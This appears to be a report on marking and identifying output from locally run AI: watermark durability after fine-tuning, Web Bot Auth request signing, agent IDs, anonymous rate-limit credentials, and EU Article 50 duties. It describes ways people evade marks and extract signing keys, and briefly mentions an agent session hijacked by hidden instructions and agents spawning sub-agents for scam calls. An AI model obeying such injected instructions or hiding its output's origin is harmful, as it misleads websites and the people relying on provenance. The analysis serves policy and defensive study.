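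More extensive training on marked text may help a watermark survive fine-tuning. In an experiment on the small, old GPT-2 architecture, Gloaguen and colleagues trained one model from scratch on about 9 billion tokens with the watermark built in, and gave an existing model the usual short distillation of about 40 million tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 91 percent of passages from the first model and 48 percent from the second, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. After as much fine-tuning on web text, the rates were much closer, at 57 and 47 percent. The researchers doubt that the approach is practical for large models because of the cost.

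Longer text can make a weakened watermark easier to detect, as it can for one damaged by editing. If the scores follow a bell curve, OpenMark's detection rates after 1,500 steps, 37 percent at the looser threshold and 17 percent at the stricter one, both correspond to an average *z* of about 1.3 or 1.4. Quadrupling the text to 800 tokens would double that average, so a detector might find around 60 to 65 percent of documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

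### The models already released

Even a perfectly durable watermark would apply only to future models. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone who keeps a copy can go on using it to generate unmarked text. By early 2025, according to Gloaguen and colleagues, the sharing site Hugging Face already hosted almost 200,000 language models, with more than 200 million total downloads.

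Publishing a marked version of an existing model wouldn't fix this, because users would have no reason to switch and the public original would undermine the mark's secrecy. Bakshi and colleagues say that OpenStamp is unsuitable for models whose original weights are public, because comparing the two versions would expose the secret alteration. The assumption behind Christ and colleagues' proof also fails when the original weights are public. Bakshi and colleagues did release marked versions of four popular open models, but by their own reasoning these can only be demonstrations. A developer who wants a secure mark has to include it in the first release and keep the unmarked version private.

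Old, unmarked models will matter less for some purposes as better ones appear. Someone who wants a local model to write difficult software will probably want a recent one, and will accept a watermark if all the recent ones have it. But the old models could remain good enough for many years for short, undemanding text, which includes most spam and fake reviews.

### What a developer gains by marking

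Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the main obstacle to watermarking text is commercial rather than technical. If one company marks its output, users who dislike being labelled can move to a competitor or run an open model locally. The company loses customers, and the misuse continues elsewhere. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, a 2026 survey, adds that the party that bears the drawbacks of watermarking, which include lower quality and extra computing, is often not the one that benefits from checking the mark.

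The argument was about hosted services, but it seems even stronger for open weights. Moving from one hosted service to another may mean a new contract and new software, whereas someone who runs models locally can often switch by downloading another file. Developers of open models also compete on public benchmarks, where a drop of two or three points in mathematics could lower their ranking. A law binding all developers would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to watermark, but Liu and colleagues doubt that regulation is enough. Some competitors will be outside the law's jurisdiction, and people can already run unmarked models.

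Developers have their own reasons to mark text. Liu and colleagues point out that a company can use a watermark to keep its model's output out of the training data for its next model, since training on such output can degrade quality. If a competitor trains a model on the marked text without permission, the watermark can also survive the training and help prove the copying. Neither use requires a public detector. However, a developer who wants only to prove ownership of the weights can more simply train the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, which leaves ordinary text unmarked.

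Resistance might also be lower if the purpose were to measure AI use in general rather than to catch individuals. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that employees have less reason to oppose a watermark that can't be used to monitor them personally. Even a faded mark could work well for this purpose. Suppose that a retrained model wrote 10 percent of the reviews on a site, and that a detector catches 17 percent of its reviews and wrongly flags 1 percent of all others. The detector would flag 2.6 percent of the site's reviews (0.10 × 17 + 0.90 × 1). Anyone who knew the two detection rates could calculate the 10 percent from the 2.6 percent, even though the detector missed most of the AI-written reviews. But the 17 percent depends on how people have altered the model, which the investigator usually won't know. The benefit would also still go mainly to the public, while the developer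 bore the cost.

### Who can run the detector

A detector that anyone can run could be the most useful kind for website owners, but it would also make the watermark easier to defeat. Liu and colleagues warn that people could keep testing their text until it passes, or work out how to imitate the mark. Restricting access avoids this, but an organisation must then decide who gets access and pay for the service, and the restrictions raise concerns about fairness and competition.

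The newest embedded watermarks rely heavily on secrecy. OpenStamp's detector needs the original weights, which the developer can't share without exposing the secret, so Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the developer offer detection as an online service. OpenMark's scoring network is small enough to share, but it must also stay private for the watermark to be secure. In both cases, the developer has to keep a detection service running for as long as people use the weights, even though it may have no commercial relationship with any of them.

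Gloaguen and colleagues consider imitation a smaller worry for open models than for hosted ones. Anyone with the weights can make the model write almost anything, and the text will carry a genuine mark. A positive detection therefore points to a model but doesn't show who produced the text or whether the model's developer approved of it.

A website would also need a separate detector for each marked model. In a test of OpenMark with three models, each detector recognised 91 to 92 percent of its own model's passages and flagged at most 1.3 percent of those from the other two. But false positives accumulate as detectors are added. If a shop checked every review with 50 independent detectors, each with a 1 percent false positive rate, about 40 percent of human-written reviews would set off at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To bring the combined rate back to 1 percent, each detector would need a false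 positive rate of about 0.02 percent. The stricter threshold needed for that would make it miss many more marked texts, especially from retrained models.

### If most people never modify a model

The best argument for embedding marks anyway is that most people never modify a model. They download a file, perhaps one that somebody has quantized to fit on a laptop, and use it as it is. For them, an embedded mark would be on by default, whereas a decoding-time mark in local software is off unless they add it. Quantization hardly weakens the embedded mark, so a detector would catch nearly as much of their text as it does in the laboratory. On this view, the mark is still useful even though experts can avoid it.

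The argument is sound for casual users, but it depends on which files they download. Someone who has never trained a model can be running one that a stranger fine-tuned or merged. Gloaguen and colleagues consider sharing and deploying edited versions a primary use of open models, and Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. This evidence doesn't establish how much text comes from altered models, because many shared versions are merely quantized, which leaves the mark intact, and a few popular files may account for most of the use.

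Suppose that half of all locally generated text came from marked models in their original or quantized form, a quarter from retrained versions, and a quarter from models that never had a mark. If detectors flagged 92 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second, as OpenMark reports, and 1 percent of the third by chance, they would flag about 50 percent of the text (0.5 × 92 + 0.25 × 17 + 0.25 × 1). That would cut the escape share among local users from about 99 percent to about 50. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the investigator has the right detectors and that nobody edits the text.

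People who want to avoid identification would not follow this mix. They can choose an older, unmarked model, which takes no more technical skill than running any other local model, so their escape share would stay close to 99 percent. If developers adopt embedded marks, these could identify much of the local AI text that users aren't trying to hide, but they would do little against fake reviews.

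## What does a signature or an agent ID prove when the model runs on the sender's machine?

A signature on a web request only ties the message to the holder of a key. It doesn't show which model produced the message, or whether any model did. Signing avoids the main weakness of watermarks because it doesn't depend on how the model chooses its words. It also works wherever the model runs, so someone with a local model can sign requests as validly as OpenAI can. But a local user can leave out a signature as easily as a watermark.

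### A signed request, line by line

Web Bot Auth is the usual name for the method in Meunier and Major's draft. An agent's operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed place on a domain. Suppose the coffee-grinder review comes from an agent whose operator owns agent.example. The table shows the main parts of the agent's request, with some values shortened.

| Part of the request | Purpose |
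|---|---|
| `POST /reviews` | Submits something to the shop's review page |
| `Host: shop.example` | Gives the name of the site |
| `Signature-Agent: sig1="agent.example"` | Shows where to find the public key (a real request has the full HTTPS address) |
| `Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1")` | Lists the signed parts: the method (POST), the site's name, the path (/reviews) and the key's location |
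| `created=1796464800; expires=1796465100` | Makes the signature valid for five minutes, in seconds since 1970 |
| `keyid="poqk…"` | Gives a fingerprint of the public key |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | Distinguishes this from other uses of signatures |
| `Signature: sig1=:jdq0…:` | Contains the signature itself |

The agent puts the values of the listed parts into a short text and signs that text with its private key. The shop fetches the key file from agent.example and finds the key whose fingerprint matches. It then rebuilds the short text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature against that text. If someone had changed the path or the site's name in transit, the check would fail. The shop can keep a copy of the key file so it doesn't have to fetch it again for later requests.

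Meunier and Major require an agent to sign only the site's address and the key's location. Anyone who intercepts a signature that covers only these can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. The fuller signature in the table also leaves out the text of the review. To cover that text, the agent has to add a hash of the request's contents and sign the hash too. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

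Someone who steals the private key can sign as the operator. The operator can remove the matching public key from the file, but the protocol cannot alert sites that have already stored a copy. In one of the draft's examples, sites may keep their copy for a day, during which the stolen key would still work.

### An unfinished standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working document on 1 September 2026. The group had planned to submit a finished specification for approval by April, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page.

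Some companies already use Web Bot Auth. Google is testing it with some of the AI agents on its own infrastructure, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google signs only some of these agents' requests, so it advises websites to keep checking IP addresses too. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for developers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish keys.

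Cloudflare's signed-agent programme applies the method to agents that act for individual users. According to Lee, end users must generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group included ChatGPT's agent, Goose, and two providers of remote browsers for other people's agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare planned to let its larger customers set one rule for all signed agents, such as allowing them while blocking other bots.

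### What the signature leaves out

Every value the agent signs in the table describes the request or the key, so none of them has to change if the operator replaces Claude with a model on a laptop. A hash of the review would tie the signature to that text, but it wouldn't show who or what wrote it. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent's identity, so a valid signature doesn't even prove that a language model took part.

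A website may still be able to guess the model from what it knows about the signer. If the shop receives a signed request from ChatGPT's agent, it can reasonably assume that an OpenAI model was involved, because OpenAI can keep the key on its own servers, out of users' reach, and has little reason to run a competitor's model in its own product. The shop can also complain to OpenAI, which can find the account behind the request. But all of this depends on trusting OpenAI's practices, because the signature would be equally valid if OpenAI used another model.

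A company that signs a request may have no way to tell which model produced it. For example, a customer of a remote-browser service can control the browser with any model, including one running at home. In an example from Meunier and Major, a user's agent signs a request, and the remote browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The two signatures show the website that both the agent and the browser were involved, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or which model was used.

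Suppose a hobbyist runs an open-weight model at home, buys a domain and publishes a key there. The shop's check succeeds just as it would for OpenAI. It shows that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key, and it lets the shop recognise the same agent next week and limit or block it. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for this use, by honest operators who want websites to recognise their clients. But a blocked hobbyist can buy another domain and start again.

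Signing also puts the hobbyist's privacy at risk. Meunier and Major warn that websites could use a key tied to one person to track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company, a role or a named bot. A home agent with its own domain may well have a key tied to one person.

The hobbyist's agent could instead operate an ordinary browser and send no signature. The shop would then receive the same kind of request from the agent as from a customer. The IETF charter explicitly excludes techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from people and other clients. The agent's behavior might still reveal that it is a bot, but the signature scheme wouldn't help detect it.

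### What an agent ID adds

An agent ID can include the facts about an agent that a bare signature lacks. In Chan and colleagues' design, each ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, rather than to the model as a whole. This is because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one with hidden instructions.

IDs could also link agents to one another. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, and has each of them make scam calls. If every sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, investigators can follow the links to the person behind the calls. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

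Proposals differ on who should issue IDs. Chan and colleagues develop a version in which the company that runs the AI system issues them, whereas in Agent Name Service a registration authority does. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five registries, among them Microsoft Entra Agent ID and the NANDA Index, and recommends NANDA's federated governance for open research communities and decentralised applications. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that name both an agent and the person or organisation that owns it, so that someone can trace an action to a responsible human.

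Another proposal treats agents somewhat like companies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Werbach suggests a basic registration that gives an agent a unique identifier and a standard one that records its function, the party responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomously it acts. In return, the operator would get certain legal protections. These could appeal to a business with a local model as much as to one with a hosted model, but they would give someone who posts fake reviews little reason to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that the EU's existing register of high-risk AI systems leaves out most agents.

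A registry can record which model an agent uses, but the record may become outdated. Suppose a business registers a customer-service agent as running on Claude and later switches to a local model to save money. The domain, key and registration remain valid, so every check succeeds. Chan and colleagues recommend a new system identifier when someone fine-tunes a model, and the same reasoning applies to replacing it. However, a business that runs its own agent would have to change the identifier itself, and outsiders might not know if it didn't.

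Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a verifiable ID from an accurate one. A verifiable ID reaches the website unaltered, comes from its stated author and belongs to the agent that presents it. It can still be inaccurate if the author attached the wrong information, deliberately or not. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation.

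*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes closing part of this gap by treating the agent's program as its identity. The program runs in a special virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof. This proof is mathematical evidence that this exact program ran, and it need not reveal the data the program used. An operator who altered the program could no longer produce a proof for the registered one. The design also ties the operator to the agent through a biometric check and keeps identity records on a blockchain.

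Even a proof of computation would catch a swapped model only if it covered the model's own computation. Many agents are fairly small programs that send prompts to a model at some address and act on the answers. The operator could put a different model behind that address without changing the program. Proving the computation of a large model is much more demanding than proving that of a small program. Secure hardware is another possible approach.

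Xu and Li propose a test that checks only whether some language model is taking part. The website's software picks random facts, writes them into a long passage and asks a question about it. The software knows the answer because it chose the facts, but the visitor has to understand the passage to find it, which a simple script presumably can't do. Eight language models answered 96.5 percent of the challenges correctly and used about 1,650 tokens on average. The test needs no help from a model's developer, so it works for local models too. But they designed it to keep scripts out of services meant for agents. It would not reveal a swapped model, because the replacement could pass too, and an agent posing as a customer would have no reason to take it.

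### Whether an ID makes an agent trustworthy

If websites treat registered agents better, dishonest operators have a reason to register too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. TRUSTe often issued certificates without making the checks it claimed to make, so sites with poor practices could get one easily, and they had more to gain from it than sites with good practices.

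Better checks would help, but they are difficult to carry out on home computers. An auditor can visit a cloud company and confirm that it runs only agents that have passed certain safety tests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that certifying companies in this way could be ineffective if many people modify and run their own agents. A registry could probably confirm who owns such an agent and how to contact the owner, but not much about the agent itself.

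Linking an agent to its user is still useful when something goes wrong. The same paper compares this link to a car's licence plate, which identifies the responsible driver without showing how well that person drives. The website doesn't need to see the user's name, because a trusted intermediary could keep it and disclose it only when there is a legal reason to. A home user could take part on the same terms as anyone else, but lending the ID to somebody else would defeat its purpose.

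### What a website can do about unregistered traffic

A website can allow unregistered visitors, challenge them, limit how much they do, or refuse them. Each choice affects people as well as agents, because an ordinary browser has no agent ID and doesn't sign its requests.

Refusing requests that lack a signature or ID does the most harm. Web Bot Auth lets a website reject an unsigned request and ask for a signature. A cooperative agent can then sign and try again, but a customer's browser can't, so specification.website warns against blocking unsigned traffic by default. Even for financial transactions, Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down AI systems without IDs rather than shutting them out, at least while the idea is experimental.

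Rate limits are less of a burden, but they mainly stop people who want to post many reviews. If the shop accepted only one review a day from each internet connection, a program in one house couldn't post a thousand overnight. The limit wouldn't stop the single review of the coffee grinder, and it would occasionally inconvenience people who share a connection in an office or a student residence.

The usual challenge is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip it if they present an ID, which would give honest operators a reason to obtain one. But a home agent could then get in by either showing an ID or solving the test. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* described CAPTCHAs as unreliable in 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then.

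Websites could also give agents a separate channel and require an ID to use it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes such channels, with simpler interfaces, faster responses and looser limits than ordinary pages. Many home users might choose one because their agents would work better there. The paper warns that the opportunity may not last, because agents will need a special channel less once they can use ordinary websites well. Someone whose agent has to pass for a customer would avoid the channel in any case.

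Several members of the working group think identification could do harm even when it works. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks what prices a website shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the website can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also feared that identification would mainly give well-resourced companies preferential access, while the struggle between websites and hidden bots continued. Alissa Cooper asked whether websites care about a bot's identity at all or only use it as a poor substitute for information about its behaviour.

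These objections are especially serious for home agents. A large company can register its agent and negotiate with Cloudflare or individual websites, but a hobbyist with a new domain has no reputation. If websites trusted only agents they knew, the owner of a harmless home agent would have a strong incentive to turn off signing and have the agent use an ordinary browser.

### Rate limits without names

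Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to limit bots without identifying them. Rescorla had argued at the November meeting that the group should protect websites from heavy traffic rather than help them discriminate between bots. The scheme works as follows:

1. The agent's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks applicants against its own policy. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
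2. When the agent first visits a website, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
3. The website, or a partner acting for it, issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
4. The agent uses the credential on later visits. Once it has reached the limit, the website can block further requests.

The website's operator can tell which anchor approved the agent but not which of the anchor's customers they are dealing with. The operator also can't use the credential to link one visit to another, although an IP address might still identify the agent.

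An agent could defeat the limit if it could get a new credential whenever the old one ran out. To prevent this, the proof in the second step includes a number called a nullifier, tied to the website's domain and a period of time. The rest of the proof looks different each time, but the nullifier stays the same during that period, so the website can detect reuse of the same endorsement. A different website would see a different nullifier, so the two couldn't compare records to track an agent across sites.

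How well the limit works depends on what an endorsement costs. Suppose the shop allows five reviews a week per credential, and someone wants an agent to post 500 in a week. The agent would need 100 endorsements. At $100 each, a fee that Rescorla and Barnes mention as one possible policy, they would cost $10,000. If the anchor required only proof of a domain name, at $10 per domain, the total would be $1,000. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that cheap registration would let one bot collect several credentials.

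For a home agent whose owner wants to cooperate, this works better than a public key on a personal domain. The owner doesn't have to reveal an identity to every website, and the scheme doesn't depend on which model the agent uses or where it runs. The main obstacle is the anchor's policy. A hobbyist can pay a fee or show ownership of a domain, but probably can't meet a requirement to be a registered company or to hold a block of IP addresses. Rescorla and Barnes want agents to reach most websites with only a few credentials. If the few anchors that websites accept serve only companies, home agents will be left out.

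Anonymity also prevents a website from keeping a list of approved or banned agents, or tracking an agent's behaviour across visits. If an agent behaves badly within its limit, the website can stop accepting the anchor, but that would punish all the anchor's other customers too.

As with signatures, an agent that poses as a customer can ignore the scheme. The limits would affect it only if the website also restricted visitors without credentials, most of whom are people. Similar cryptography could give people their own credentials, but that raises separate problems. The proposal is also at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had little security analysis. The working group is taking it seriously, however, and gave it 40 minutes on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting, as much as Meunier and Major's draft (IETF, 2026).

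### Signing keys in installed software

A company that hosts an agent can keep the signing key on its own servers. Software that signs on a user's computer must either have the key there or use a server to sign. The same applies to Content Credentials, the signed records that C2PA's standard attaches to images and other files. The computer's owner controls its storage and memory, so they may be able to copy the key or alter the program that uses it. A signature made on a user's computer is therefore weaker evidence than one made on a company's server. It shows that someone with access to the key signed the file, but that person may also have written the record.

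This matters to someone who wants a false record, but makes little difference to someone who only wants to avoid an AI label, because a local image generator doesn't have to sign anything. Suppose the reviewer generates a picture of the coffee grinder at home, extracts the key from a photo editor and signs a record that describes the picture as an ordinary photograph. The shop's check would succeed, and the shop would have apparently good evidence that the picture is a real photograph. It would have learned very little from a picture with no record.

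Software makers can limit the damage, but each method has a drawback. If every copy of a program has the same key, one theft compromises them all, and cancelling the key also stops honest users from signing. If each copy has its own key, the maker can cancel just the misused one, but must first learn of the misuse. A secure chip can make a key very hard to copy, but the owner might still get the program to sign a misleading record. C2PA's security evaluation can require good protection for keys but can't control what people later do with their own computers.

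Signing on the maker's server keeps the key away from users. However, the server has to rely on the program on the user's computer to report how the picture was made. A modified program could report that a picture from a local model was a camera photograph. The user also gives up some of the privacy of working locally, since the maker can tell at least that someone signed a file and when.

The problem is hardest to avoid in open-source software, because anyone can read and change the code. If the developers of a program like Goose put one signing key in the public download, everyone would have it, and a signature would no longer distinguish Goose from any other program. They could give each user a separate key, but a signature would then identify an installation that its owner can modify. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content has an exception for local signing keys.

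## Who must mark AI output when the weights are public?

EU rules require less of local software than of hosted services in several ways, including the exception for signing keys. The most important difference is that EU law puts the duty to mark AI output on whoever supplies a finished AI system, such as a chatbot or an image generator. A developer who publishes only a model's weights doesn't have this duty, and a private person who runs those weights at home doesn't have to label the results. A local model can therefore produce unmarked text without anyone breaking the law.

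### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes four main duties. Providers must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must mark the output of their generative systems. Deployers, roughly the organisations that use AI systems in their work, must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and some published text.

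Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, providers must make a means of detection available as well as marking the output. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

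Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July according to the National Law Review (2026), gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). The other duties applied from 2 August without a grace period. Nobody has to add marks to content generated before that date.

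Some output needs no mark, even from a large hosted service. The European Commission excludes source code, very short text, spelling corrections, translations, and messages that only other machines will read. It also excludes an agent's web requests and browser actions, because people don't normally see them. Article 50(2) therefore doesn't require agents to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth or anything similar. If an agent posts a long product review, the marking duty covers the review's text but not the request that delivers it.

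The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's answers to the harder cases below are provisional.

### Why a model is not a system

The Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The provider need not charge money or be based in the EU. A company outside the EU can also be a provider if people in the EU use its system's output, although the European Commission doesn't think incidental or unforeseeable use is enough. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, according to Springlex (2024), an annotated copy of the Act.

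Article 50(2) applies to those who supply AI systems, and the Act distinguishes a system from a model. Recital 97, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as essential components that need further components, "for example a user interface", to become AI systems. A developer who uploads only a file of weights has therefore supplied a model rather than a system.

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 50, as paragraph 23 of the guidelines confirms. Paragraph 24 exempts open-source components, including models and tools, unless they are AI systems themselves. Recital 103, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* reproduces, also counts models as components and mentions open repositories as one way to distribute them.

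Many open-weight models have licences that restrict how people may use them, so they may not qualify as free and open-source. This hardly matters for marking, because paragraph 27 places general-purpose models and other generative models outside Article 50 whatever their licence. The European Commission only encourages their developers to build in marking, mainly because this would help the companies that turn models into products.

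Article 55 could still impose a binding marking duty on some model developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. Paragraph 27 says that model-level marking may be part of this work "where appropriate". Regulators could therefore argue for marks in the largest open-weight models, but this is far from a general requirement.

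There is a reasonable case for placing the duty on system providers, since they usually control the decoder. If an unmarked open-weight model powers a hosted chatbot, the chatbot's provider still has to mark the output. The arrangement fails when the person who assembles the system is also its only user, because there may then be no company that the Act regulates as a system provider.

The boundary also gives companies an incentive to describe their products as components. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. The company could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Those outcomes are mainly explained by differences in privacy law, but a developer who wants to avoid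 Article 50 could similarly argue that its weights are separate from the software that runs them.

### How marks in open weights became optional

A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved it as adequate. Its first version would have gone further than the Act.

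*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), published in December, would have required signatories who released open-weight models to encode marks in the weights during training. All signatories with generative models would also have had to make sure, before putting the models on the market, that the output was marked. The draft's glossary acknowledges that the security of a mark in a downloadable model is "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. Such marks can also fade when people retrain the model.

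The requirement had disappeared by the March 2026 *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, in which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) said they had made measures voluntary where these went beyond the Act. They gave this general legal explanation and did not say that marks in weights had failed technically. The law firm Cooley points out in *EU AI Act* (2026) that the change puts more of the burden on companies that build products from other people's models, since they can't assume a model comes with a watermark, though contracts or industry practice might still come to require one.

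The final version of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared in June. It describes watermarking by model developers as "encouraged", which it defines as optional and not legally required.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks encoded in open weights | Required | No separate measure | No separate measure |
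| Marking by model developers in general | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Terms against removing marks, for open-source releases | Same as for other products | A notice in the documentation is enough | A notice is enough, and concerns only metadata |
| Secrecy of signing keys | No specific rule | Required | Required, except where the setting doesn't allow it |

The last two rows matter most to people who write local software. Signatories normally have to forbid users from intentionally removing metadata marks. An open-source licence lets people change the software as they like, so such a ban could conflict with the licence. The code therefore allows signatories to instead tell users in a notice that leaving the marks in place is best practice.

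The exception for signing keys gives "a local deployment scenario" as its example. It excuses the provider from keeping the key secret but not from signing the file. An image program that works entirely offline would still have to attach a signed record.

Neither exception removes the duty to watermark. For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but anything longer than 200 tokens must have one. The coffee-grinder review, at about 400 tokens, would be long enough.

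The shop still might not be able to check it, because Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories restrict text detectors to verified experts, much as Anthropic does, until the technology becomes more reliable. Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector. Investigators could then avoid trying every company's detector in turn.

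### Which open-weight developers signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories known for open-weight models include Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have released both open-weight and closed models, also signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list, and neither is Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

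Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that non-signatories can show compliance by other means, though they may have to answer more requests for information. Article 50 applies to DeepSeek's hosted chatbot in the EU whether or not the company signs the code.

A signature also doesn't necessarily mean that a company will mark the output of its downloadable models. The code applies to signatories as providers of AI systems. Companies that supply models separately may join voluntarily, and the commitments then apply to their models "as appropriate". The public list doesn't show in what capacity each company signed, and the code's specific sentence on models only encourages watermarking. Meta's signature therefore probably commits it to marking what its own assistant produces, but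 not what people generate with a downloaded Llama model. The code could also be read as committing Mistral, for instance, to watermarking the output of its open weights, but that seems less likely.

### Agents that have to identify themselves

Article 50(1) adds a different duty for agents that deal with people. Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict when the agent will meet a person, the provider must design it to disclose both facts whenever contact is reasonably likely. An agent that emails the maker of a coffee grinder to negotiate a refund should therefore say that it is an AI system and name the customer.

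It is less clear what the agent must do when it posts a review. The European Commission says that Article 50(1) covers direct, two-way exchanges, and a review is usually a one-way message, but the Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks. An agent that answers other customers' replies to its review would come closer to those examples.

The duty to disclose, like the duty to mark, falls on the agent's provider. The developer of an open-source agent would have to include the disclosure by default, but a home user could delete the instruction that produces it, and Article 50(1) doesn't require a private user to restore it.

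### A lab that posts bare weights

A lab that uploads a language model's weights to a public repository, with a description and the settings needed to load them, has supplied a model and doesn't have to mark its output. If the lab also runs a free demonstration page where visitors can chat with the model, it is the provider of that page and must mark the text generated there, but the download remains outside Article 50.

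It is unclear how much software the lab can add before the package becomes a system. Recital 97 mentions a user interface only as an example. Stable Diffusion's original release included a script that turned a prompt into a picture, so it was closer to a working system than weights alone would be. The guidelines' discussion of components does not settle whether a command-line script is enough to make the package a system.

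Some of the official wording is unclear about the distinction between models and systems. Paragraph 24 exempts components that don't constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". A model becomes part of a system as soon as someone builds one around it, so a strict reading would nearly cancel the exemption. The Commission can hardly intend that, because paragraph 27 places models outside Article 50. The Commission's page on signing the code also describes model providers as organisations that develop "an AI system", although it treats them separately from system providers.

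### A free desktop app with a model inside

A company that offers a chat program with a model included is supplying an AI system, so it must mark the output even if the program is free, open-source and works offline. It could add a decoding-time watermark and use an existing detector that meets the requirements. If the model comes from another developer, the company is still responsible for checking that the output carries a suitable mark.

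A user could still remove the watermarking step from an open-source program. The European Commission's definition of robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks, but the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. Switching the watermark on by default and warning users against removing it is presumably enough to comply.

Many local programs come without a model and let the user choose one from a catalogue. The program's developer can say that it supplies only a tool, and the model's developer can say that it supplies only a component. If both are right, the user creates the system by downloading the model, and neither developer has to mark anything.

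A regulator could reply that a program designed to fetch and run models is, in practice, an AI system. This argument is strong for a program that installs a recommended model on first use, and weaker for a general software library that developers use in many ways. The guidelines don't cover either case. Whether such programs count as AI systems could affect a lot of locally generated text, because a watermark built into a popular program would mark the output of every model people run in it, including older models with no watermark in their weights.

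The marking duty may not apply to someone who shares a program as a hobby. Although a private individual can be a provider, and the exclusion for personal use protects only deployers, the Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A company that gives away the same program to promote its paid services would therefore still have the duty.

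### A firm that fine-tunes a model for its own use

A firm that downloads a model, trains it on its own documents and gives employees a chat window has put an AI system into service for its own use. The European Commission gives the developer of an in-house chatbot as an example of a provider. It also says a company becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The firm described here started with only a model and built the rest of the system, so the case for treating it as a provider is at least as strong.

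In that case the firm has to mark the text, even though no other company is involved. Paragraph 87 allows an exception for internal industrial and business uses, but only if three conditions hold:

- The output is strictly technical, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions.
- Only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisation will read and use it.
- The firm doesn't intend to share the output outside the company, and has safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

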